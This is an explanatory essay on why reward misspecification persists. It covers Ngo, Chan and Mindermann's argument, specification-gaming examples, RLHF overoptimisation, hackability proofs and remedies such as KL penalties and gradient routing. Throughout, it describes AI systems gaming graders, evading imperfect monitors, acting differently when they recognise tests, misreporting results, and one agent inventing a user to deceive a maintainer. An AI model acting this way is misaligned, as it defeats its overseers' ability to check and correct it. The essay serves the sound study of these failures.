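# Why reward misspecification is hard to avoid when training AI on complex tasks

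## What Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the scores an AI system receives in training and what its designers want. It matters because much of modern AI training relies on scores. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the wrong behaviour scores highly, the algorithm reinforces it just as efficiently.

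Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that such mismatches will persist and become harder to notice as AI takes on more difficult work. When the paper appeared, Ngo was at OpenAI, Chan at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mindermann at Oxford and the research institute Mila. Their position paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Their conclusion that such systems could escape human control also depends on several claims about the goals that AI systems learn, but the claim about rewards comes first and does not depend on the others.

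### Terms

RL researchers call the system being trained a policy, because formally it is a rule that turns situations into actions. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The reward function is the rule that assigns scores. The grader is whatever produces those scores in practice, such as a few lines of code, a set of automatic tests, a person or another AI model.

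Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customer records, and scores a coding model by the share of tests its program passes. That share is the proxy reward, the number that training uses. The true reward is the score that would match what the company wants, and nobody has written it down. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers would get full marks on the proxy reward without sorting anything, so its true reward would be zero.

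Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's actual preferences. Reward hacking means gaining high reward by exploiting the mismatch, as the program with the stored answers does. Another name for this is specification gaming, a term researchers also use outside RL for any system that meets its literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

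A policy tampers with its reward when it changes the mechanism that computes or records the reward, for instance by overwriting the file that holds its scores. Ngo and colleagues note that their definition of misspecification has to exclude tampering. Otherwise, almost every reward function would count as misspecified, and the term would no longer distinguish good reward functions from bad ones. Even if a reward function ranked every way of doing the task exactly as the designer would, a policy with access to the score file could get the highest reward by ignoring the task and writing in the maximum score.

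For many tasks, nobody can write the reward function as code. A good summary, for example, is easier to recognise than to define. RL from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements. People compare or rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then grades far more of the policy's outputs than people could read. People may approve of a bad output, and the reward model may predict approval that people would not give. A policy can gain reward from either mistake.

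### The argument step by step

The part of the paper that deals with rewards makes four claims, each building on the one before.

1. Judging a policy's behaviour reliably is difficult even in very simple environments. The support consists of recorded cases: Ngo and colleagues cite a list by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues of systems that met a hand-written objective without doing what its author meant. They trace part of the difficulty to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.
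2. Human feedback removes only the most obvious errors. Here too the support is things that happened, among them a claw that only looked to its human judges as if it were grasping a ball, and language models that, as Stiennon and colleagues found, could please a reward model with text that people rated badly.
3. Correct rewards become harder to specify as policies grow more capable and their outputs more complex. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues for this, but the claim reaches well beyond those experiments and is mainly a forecast.
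4. Policies that understand how people train and grade them can exploit flaws selectively, where supervisors are unlikely to notice. Penalising the misbehaviour that supervisors do detect may then reward subtler misbehaviour. This is a forecast as well. The early evidence for it concerns whether models have the necessary knowledge, which is a weaker thing than using it to deceive a grader.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use three hypothetical cases to extend their argument from simple environments to complex work. A policy rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most reward through illegal market manipulation. One rewarded for novel scientific findings might earn the most by faking experimental data, and one rewarded for popular software might design addictive user interfaces. In all three cases, the reward depends on something easy to measure, such as profits or users, while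 establishing the harm takes an investigation.

The cases are believable partly because people with similar incentives have done the same things. But auditors, journals and regulators have long experience of such conduct, and they catch some of it. Ngo also acknowledged that the recorded cases prove little on their own. In the argument's first version, the solo forum post *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (richard_ngo, August 2022), Ngo called them "toy examples with few real-world effects". So the argument needs a reason why closer scrutiny would not deal with the larger cases as they come up.

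### Why closer scrutiny might not be enough

The reason Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give is situational awareness, which is a policy's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including how people train and grade it. The term comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A policy with a lot of situational awareness could use the fact that it is a machine learning system, along with information about what its supervisors are looking for, what would displease them, and how people might deploy other copies of it.

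Richard Ngo expected this ability to develop without anyone intending it, because it helps with ordinary work. A policy that plans a task should include only steps it can carry out, which requires some information about its own capabilities. A policy that estimates whether its answer is right does better if it can account for the common failures of similar systems. The problem is that the same skill extends to facts such as which reward the supervisor will assign or which tests developers use to check for misbehaviour.

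A policy could use those facts to follow instructions most of the time and depart from them where doing so earns more reward and is hard to see. Supervisors penalise the departures they notice, so training makes noticeable departures rarer and leaves the others alone or strengthens them. Developers who see less deception as training goes on cannot tell from that alone whether the policy has become more honest or more careful to avoid detection. Ngo supports this by arguing that finding a clever way to solve a hard task takes the same reasoning skills as finding a clever way to make people believe it is solved, and that both raise the reward.

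In the forum post, Ngo expected that before policies understood their own training well, good goals such as obedience and honesty would mostly drive their behaviour, and people would gradually notice and penalise the exceptions. On this account, ordinary correction works until the policy can predict what the people correcting it will see.

To take this step, Ngo and colleagues point out, a policy only has to detect that different behaviour earns reward in different parts of training. It need not plan or have long-term goals. Developers cannot easily hide the difference with simulated test situations, because detecting a fake is typically easier than making a convincing one. A policy may go further and become reward-seeking, choosing its behaviour by what it believes the grader will reward. Following Cotra, Ngo called this "playing the training game". A policy can also hack its reward without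 being reward-seeking, because training has reinforced a habit that happens to score well.

The paper's tests of situational awareness are limited. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, correctly answered 85% of two-choice questions about itself, where guessing would score about 50%. One question asked whether Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, or Frank Sinatra had been more relevant to its development. In another test, the authors showed GPT-4 the opening paragraphs of ten news articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data, which ended in September 2021. It classified all ten correctly, which random guessing would do about once in a thousand tries. When the authors removed every mention of dates, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers.

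Results like these show that a model has learned some facts about itself, but not that it chooses answers because of what a grader will miss. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann later wrote that newer findings had superseded their early experiments. The trend since then has gone the way they expected. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable, and that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

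### When faking pays

A small calculation makes the logic of penalties easier to follow. The example is not from the paper, and its numbers are invented.

A policy can attempt a task honestly or fake the result. Honest work succeeds with probability p and earns 1; if it fails it earns nothing. Faked work gets past the grader with probability q and also earns 1, but if the grader catches it the policy loses c. The expected reward from faking is therefore q − (1 − q)c, and faking pays when

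q − (1 − q)c > p.

If q = 0.6 and c = 0.5, faking earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average. On a hard task, where honest work succeeds one time in five (p = 0.2), faking earns twice as much as honest work, so RL will tend to reinforce it. On an easy task with p = 0.9, honest work earns more than twice as much as faking. If a better grader lets only 30% of fakes through, faking earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, which is less than honest work earns on either task.

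Better grading therefore works as long as q stays low. But q depends on the method of faking as much as on the grader. Suppose the policy knows a crude method that passes 30% of the time and a subtle one that passes 60% of the time. On the hard task, the crude method gets an average reward of −0.05, honest work 0.2 and the subtle method 0.4. The penalty discourages the crude method, but training moves the policy towards the subtle one. Ngo and colleagues have this mechanism in mind when they warn about penalising detected misbehaviour.

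Rearranging the inequality shows that faking is the better strategy when its pass rate q exceeds (p + c)/(1 + c). With c = 0.5, that threshold is about 0.93 on the easy task and 0.47 on the hard one. On an impossible task it is one third, so the grader would have to catch at least two in three fakes to make faking no better than doing nothing.

A higher penalty can deter the subtle method, but it also penalizes honest work that real graders flag by mistake. At c = 2, the subtle method earns −0.2 and is no longer worth using. But if c were 10 and the grader wrongly flagged one honest attempt in twenty, honest work on the hard task would earn about −0.3, and the policy would do best by attempting nothing.

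A more capable policy succeeds honestly more often and fakes more convincingly, so p and q both rise. Which rises faster matters most for the paper's forecast, but the formula doesn't determine this. Developers also tend to move on to harder tasks as models improve, which lowers p again. And RL can only reinforce what a policy tries, so a policy that never attempts a fake never learns that faking is rewarded.

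Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, examines the same incentive more fully. Baum considers agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation, and concludes that more training can make these agents better at evading the monitor, and that a better monitor helps but does not remove the underlying problem. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model and likewise finds that penalties can restore honest effort on tasks a system is confident of solving, but can favour concealed cheating on other tasks.

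### Where the argument leads, and how it changed

Ngo and colleagues argue that if rewards err in the same direction across many tasks, a policy could learn a misaligned goal, such as being as convincing as possible regardless of the truth. It might later seek power to achieve that goal. They think misaligned goals could arise even without misspecification, because something else, such as acquiring resources, may regularly accompany reward during training, or because the policy may come to focus on the mechanism that records the reward.

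In August 2022, richard_ngo presented an earlier version of the argument in a forum post. The post followed an imagined AGI through three phases of training and introduced situational awareness only in the second, after the policy had acquired goals. The paper discusses situational awareness before goals, so its claim about hard-to-detect reward hacking no longer depends on a theory of what AI systems want. The post also included a fourth hypothetical case, in which a policy that learned to value human approval might withhold unwelcome information in conversation or play down evidence of its mistakes. It presented all four cases as policies learning undesirable goals, such as valuing profitable trades for their own sake. In the paper, the cases concern which behaviour would earn the most reward, which is easier to test because an experimenter can measure reward directly but can only infer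 a goal.

Ngo also gained two co-authors, and the tone became more cautious. The post opens by predicting that, without substantial action to prevent it, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. In the revised paper of 2025, they "could learn" to pursue such goals. The paper also adds tests on GPT-4 and a series of updates, dated March 2025, that describe newer experiments. Some of these experiments bear directly on graders. In one, language models that had earned reward for milder hacks in simulated environments occasionally went on to edit their own reward function.

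Ngo, Chan and Mindermann concede that many of their concepts "remain abstract and informal", and they ask for future work to formalise and test their hypotheses. Among the remedies they discuss is scalable oversight, which tries to supervise work that people cannot evaluate unaided, often with help from AI. They find no consensus on whether it will work for systems far more capable than people, but they see "some reason for optimism" in the results so far. They also expect that many useful lines of research remain untried, because the field was so small until recently. They warn that their survey covers little research from after 2022, so their judgement of the remedies rests mostly on early versions of them.

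## The case that rewards will stay flawed

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann take most of their recorded cases from a public list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI lab DeepMind, compiled in April 2018. She merged several earlier collections into 30 examples and invited people to submit more. The list is limited to specification gaming, so a merely surprising solution does not qualify. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports around 60 examples. An unofficial copy of the list saved in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has roughly the same number, so the list seems to have grown little since 2020.

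Each entry describes what happened and names its source, which may be a journal article or a tweet. One tweet describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded speed and penalised hitting the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. Many entries involve evolutionary algorithms, which keep the highest-scoring candidates and vary them, so the problem is not limited to RL.

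Deciding what belongs on the list takes judgement. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and helped it win. The move doesn't count as gaming, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. Krakovna and colleagues put such moves on the same spectrum as the list's entries, and admit they have no objective way to divide it.

### Four causes

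The table shows one example of each cause that Krakovna and colleagues discuss.

| Cause | What the designer wanted | What earned reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for intermediate steps | A boat that finishes a race quickly | Hitting green blocks along the track | Went in circles, hitting the same blocks |
| Incomplete description of the outcome | A red Lego block on top of a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | Flipped the red block over |
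| Simulator error | A simulated robot that walks | Apparently, any movement along the ground | Hooked its legs together and slid |
| Fooled human judge | A robot hand that grasps a ball | Approval from people watching through a camera | Hovered between the camera and the ball |

Designers reward intermediate steps because an agent that begins by acting at random may never finish a race, and so never earn a reward to learn from. The extra points can change which behaviour scores best. In a case from 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on every approach. If moving away had lost it as many points as approaching earned, a full circle would have scored zero. Rewards built this way, called potential-based rewards, do not change which policy is best. This cause of misspecification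 therefore has a known remedy, at least where designers can measure progress.

No such formula exists for an incomplete description. In the Lego task, the reward should also have required the red block to be the right way up and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue one. It is easy to forget one of these conditions, even with only two blocks.

At least a dozen entries exploit errors in a simulator or a game. The walking robot pushed one leg into the other, and an error in the physics software turned this into a force that moved the robot along. In another case, from 1998, an evolved program for landing aircraft applied forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned the program a perfect score.

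The robot hand fooled its judges because they saw only a flat image. A reward model can also go wrong when no human judge has been fooled. In the Atari game *Private Eye*, a learned reward model gave an agent reward for actions that looked as if they would lead to a suspect's capture but did not. Krakovna and colleagues note that further human feedback can correct such errors.

A slightly wrong reward may do no harm while the learning algorithm is too weak to find the loophole, but a better algorithm might find it. A reward function that worked for one system can therefore fail for its successor even if nobody has changed it, so designers have to specify tasks more accurately as algorithms improve. This is the best reason to expect the problem to last, because it applies even when designers are careful.

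Ngo and colleagues cite an appendix to a 2022 paper on automated theorem proving by Guillaume Lample and colleagues as another case of a system exploiting bugs in its training environment. This can happen even though software can check every step of a proof, because the checking software is part of the environment, and exploiting a bug in it can earn as much reward as a valid proof.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

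The best-measured early case with language models comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In the main result, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

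In that run, the policy was penalised for drifting too far from the model it started as. The team then varied the penalty, using an earlier version of the reward model, to test stronger optimisation. At first people liked the summaries more. As optimisation got stronger, people's ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the summaries it scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

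The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller reward model scored a summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added at the end.

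These mistakes matter little on ordinary summaries, where the larger reward model agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. But RL trains the policy to produce more of whatever scores well, including summaries that score well only by mistake, so the policy drifts towards summaries that the reward model grades least reliably.

Ngo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that language models trained with RLHF "frequently" exploit their reward models. That is too strong a claim for this experiment, because the collapse came when the team deliberately optimised too hard. The experiment better supports their more modest claim that human feedback removes the obvious errors and leaves others. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised against ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than with the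 reward models, and at a much lower level.

### A proof that hacks exist

Could a designer avoid all this by choosing a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never conflicts with it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost never possible in a strict sense. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

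J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the total rewards a policy can expect under each function. Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. This proxy is hackable because the robot can raise its proxy score by choosing the option that is worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

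This pair of rewards is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Suppose the robot can also act at random, and one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and does nothing else. Its expected reward is 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

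A proxy reward is hackable if some change in policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), this is possible unless the two reward functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Small changes in probability therefore produce small changes in reward, and wherever the proxy omits a distinction that the designer cares about, some small change will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy does not help, because small changes are still possible among them. If the set of policies is finite, however, useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist.

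The theorem proves that a bad switch exists, but not that training would ever make it. RL starts from a particular policy and moves in steps, and the theorem makes no assumption about the path those steps take. It also doesn't measure how much harm the switch would do. In the cleaning robot example, the owner loses a tenth of a room. The definition also counts cases that nobody would worry about. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would score badly on dishes and very well on human values, but no one expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

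Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In 2022 they also thought that developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical, but obtains a guarantee against hacking only by limiting the comparison to two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues' theorem does rule out a general proof of safety for a simplified reward, so any assurance has to come from somewhere else, such as limits on which policies training can reach.

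### Objections to the list

Krakovna's list cannot show how often rewards go wrong, because she asked people for failures and hardly anyone writes up a reward function that worked as expected. Skalse and colleagues cite one of the few counts that includes successes, in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Those proxies were flawed on purpose, so the figure does not show how often ordinary rewards fail, but it does show that a flawed reward can turn out to be harmless.

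A second complaint is that the settings are artificial. The forum post *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* points out that almost all examples in such collections come from demonstrations and toy environments. Krakovna and her DeepMind colleagues answer that a simulator bug is one instance of a false assumption, and that designers make false assumptions everywhere. Someone building a traffic management system may assume, probably without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. More complex tasks have more such details to miss.

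This answer explains why errors would carry over to real systems, though a city would presumably test its traffic system far more thoroughly than a hobbyist tests a walking robot. Examples from deployed systems have also begun to appear. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave high scores to mentions of goblins and similar creatures, and OpenAI trained further models on the resulting outputs. Several versions of ChatGPT then kept mentioning goblins. The harm was trivial, but the reward was an ordinary commercial one, and its developers missed the error.

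Krakovna has found that people who see one example of a reward loophole often say the designer could simply have closed it, but find this harder to say after seeing 50, since each loophole is obvious only in hindsight. Krakovna argues that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale. The number of examples alone does not prove that, because 50 loopholes in 50 different tasks might need only one repair each.

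One entry gives better support because the repair failed. A researcher wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from reproducing faster. The system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When the researcher randomised the test's inputs to prevent this, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so enough of them passed the test. Other repairs do work, such as in a simulated game of hide-and-seek where hiders occasionally learned to grab a box and run away with it forever. A penalty for leaving the play area apparently stopped them.

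The list is good evidence that capable people overlook loopholes even in environments they built themselves and could inspect completely. Its cases date from the 1980s to the 2020s and involve several kinds of algorithm, so the problem isn't limited to one technique. The list doesn't show how common the failures are, how serious they would be in real use, or whether repeated fixes would eventually remove every loophole.

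### The gridworlds, rebuilt for language models

Controlled experiments can go further because researchers also record the successes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small grid environments from 2017, so that language models could read the grid as text and choose moves. In five of them, the reward the agent can observe deliberately differs from a hidden score for what the designer wants. In one of these five, a shortcut to the goal crosses a penalised tile, but crossing it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

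Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them on the task. In the supervisor environment, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. In a gardening environment, where an agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score.

These gaps are weaker evidence of reward hacking than they appear. The prompts gave the grid and the available moves but nothing about the task or the rewards, and all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The researchers tried adding instructions in only one case, a grid version of the boat race, where telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. The model's reasoning version scored 48.4 without that instruction. Good scores could also be misleading. In an environment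 with an off switch, the reasoning version earned a high safety score because it misidentified the switch as an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are more informative. They used RL on four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both observed reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two. After training on the supervisor environment, the largest model reached about 40 on observed reward and about 25 on the hidden score. On the boat race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and more precise credit for individual steps did not change such outcomes where the researchers tried them.

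They attribute this to exploration, because the models immediately found an easy source of reward and never tried the intended behaviour. Their numbers suggest another reason in the boat race. The untrained reasoning model completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the trained models got from their loop, so a model that tried a lap would have gained little. The supervisor environment is a clearer case of misspecification, because the shortcut there earns more reward than the intended behaviour when nobody is watching.

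Models sometimes failed even when the reward was correct. In an environment where the observed reward and the hidden score were the same, the smaller models learned to walk into water, because dying quickly reduced their reward less than wandering about. The original designers deliberately built in the mismatches between reward and score, so the study shows what RL does with a flawed reward, but not how often developers write one by accident.

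### Who holds the position now

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF who led the team that ran the summarisation experiments, is one of the people most worried about the learned rewards he helped to create. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Field, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, regard RLHF as a temporary measure because it gives systems an incentive to score highly rather than to help people. Field adds that AI systems are learning to game the grading.

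Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub, then invented a user to help persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable. This was not a toy example, since it happened on a real website with a real person. But it is less direct as evidence about rewards, because training may have rewarded similar deception, or the agent may have generalised badly from sound rewards, and we can't tell which from this episode alone.

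Rogero defends the position for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Rogero's argument is close to that of Ngo and colleagues, and Rogero adds that nobody has yet found a remedy that holds up as AI rapidly becomes more capable. But Rogero reports broad agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce reward hacking, and finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack rewards more often.

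## The case that flawed rewards can be corrected or tolerated

Few critics of Ngo and colleagues expect developers to write perfect rewards. Some think graders can improve fast enough to catch the flaws that matter. Others think that a flawed reward does little harm if training stops early enough, or that a system trained on a flawed reward may still do what its developers intended.

### Judging work and doing it

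Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, argued for better graders in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted to build a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, with people checking its work. This plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, which he called "a very general principle that holds across many domains". A sudoku solution, for example, takes seconds to check but much longer to find. If most work is like this, people can supervise systems that are better at it than they are.

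Some work will be too hard for people to judge alone, so scalable oversight uses AI to help them. A critic model can search a long program for bugs and point to one line, so the person only has to check that line. In debate, two models defend opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that developers can still pay people to judge most outputs but eventually won't be able to, and that AI assistance would then make the judge's job easier.

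Leike accepts that evaluation is not always easier than generation. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he observed that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He claimed that evaluation is easier in academic research, including alignment research. He said of the various proposals for scalable oversight, "We don't really know how well they work".

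Ngo, Chan and Mindermann object that deceptive strategies may be easier to produce than to detect. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal by Leike, argued that rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. The commenter therefore denied that evaluating research is easier than producing it when Goodhart's law is the main problem. Another participant thought it very unclear how big a problem this would be for alignment research.

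The two sides are partly comparing different things. Leike compares checking honest work with doing it, while the objection compares detecting a fake with making one. A reviewer may find it easy to follow a correct proof and still miss an invented dataset, because repeating an experiment takes much longer than inventing its results. But fakes are not always harder to detect than to make, since Ngo and colleagues themselves expect policies to recognize simulated tests. This is probably because a developer who simulates the real world has to get every detail right, while a policy has to fake only what its grader will look at.

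Anthropic has tried something close to Leike's plan. In its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude agents researched ten kinds of alignment failure, and another copy of Claude checked about 1,600 transcripts of their work for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Cheating would have been harder to detect from the finished research alone. Anthropic already knew that Claude could cheat on such work by taking test labels from a remote server or reporting only the best results. The company was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tended to appear in its written reasoning, but warned that this might not be true of future models.

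### Correcting one generation after another

Leike also expected to improve his methods by trial and error. A contributor to *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that if capabilities grow smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models what was missing and add it before they train the next. The contributor makes an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* adds that today's models are already fairly capable and well aligned, so developers can use them to monitor their successors.

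Trial and error works only on errors that developers can see. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tested what happens when developers can't see them all. They gave small language models a flawed reward and a monitor that made systematic mistakes. When they penalised the hacks the monitor flagged, the models learned to hack in ways it missed. Ngo and colleagues had predicted this effect, and here it appeared in models without much situational awareness.

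Hu and colleagues, working with Alex Cloud of Anthropic, also propose a remedy called GRAFT. When the monitor flags an attempt, the reward stays the same, but training may change only a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete at the end. Deleting them removed or reduced the hacking, including hacks the monitor could not detect, and the models still got better at the intended task. This is probably because flagged and unflagged hacks depend on much the same learned behaviour, so the removable parameters end up holding both. Their paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), covers RL on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In a further test, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on frontier-model transcripts that contained hacks, and it learned from them without learning to hack. If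 the method works at full scale, a grader could be useful without catching every hack.

Correction seems to be working on the newest commercial models, at least on the surface. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often models cheat in environments built to tempt them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). A developer who measured Fable 5.2 only in obvious tests would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers used in some of its solutions, so convincingly that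 peralice at first mistook the grader's flags for bugs. The results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

### How far to optimise

If some flaws will always get past the grader, developers can limit how hard training exploits them. The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used in their summarisation experiments does this. It replaces the reward r for an output with

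r − λ log(π/π₀),

where π is the probability the policy now gives that output, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ = 0.1 and training has made some odd summary 100 times more likely. The penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46, so the policy gains from the change only if the reward model overrates the summary by more than that. The average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's outputs is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the policy has moved from where it started.

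Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far is too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised against the small ones and watched the large one's score. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the policy produces n outputs and keeps the one the small reward model likes most. The true reward, measured as a gain over the starting model, followed the curve

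true reward = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls, and is back to zero at d = 10. Halving β moves the peak out to d = 10 and doubles its height, so a more accurate reward model allows more optimisation as well as giving better results.

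Best-of-n moves slowly along this curve. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives a d of about 2.4, and reaching the peak at a d of 5 would take about 200 billion outputs. RL can move much further, and Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve to it. They also found that the drift penalty worked much like stopping training early, and did not measurably improve the true reward achieved at a given distance. A developer therefore still has to judge when to stop without seeing the true reward.

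Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan offer a guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the starting model. If that correlation is ρ, and a new policy raises the proxy reward by G, then

gain in true reward ≥ (G − D√(1 − ρ²))/ρ.

Here both gains are in standard deviations, and D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies behave. It grows faster than KL when the new policy does things the old one rarely did. With ρ = 0.8 and D = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. At D = 3, the proxy gain has to exceed 1.8 to guarantee any true gain. Skalse and colleagues showed that almost any simplified reward can be hacked by some policy. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid that result by restricting how far the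 new policy may move from the old one, and their penalty prevented hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four settings, including RLHF.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens without such a restriction. The agent in the paper knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. The paper compares two robots built without any information about what people want. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world into something people would hate. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

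Marklund and colleagues then give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe with virtually any such reward, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about human preferences. They measure that information in bits, and a person's choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit. But they also prove that under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This supports tolerating a flawed reward at moderate capability, but the case fails if capability keeps growing and the reward stays fixed. Developers do revise their rewards, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this has usually been enough to fix reward hacking so far.

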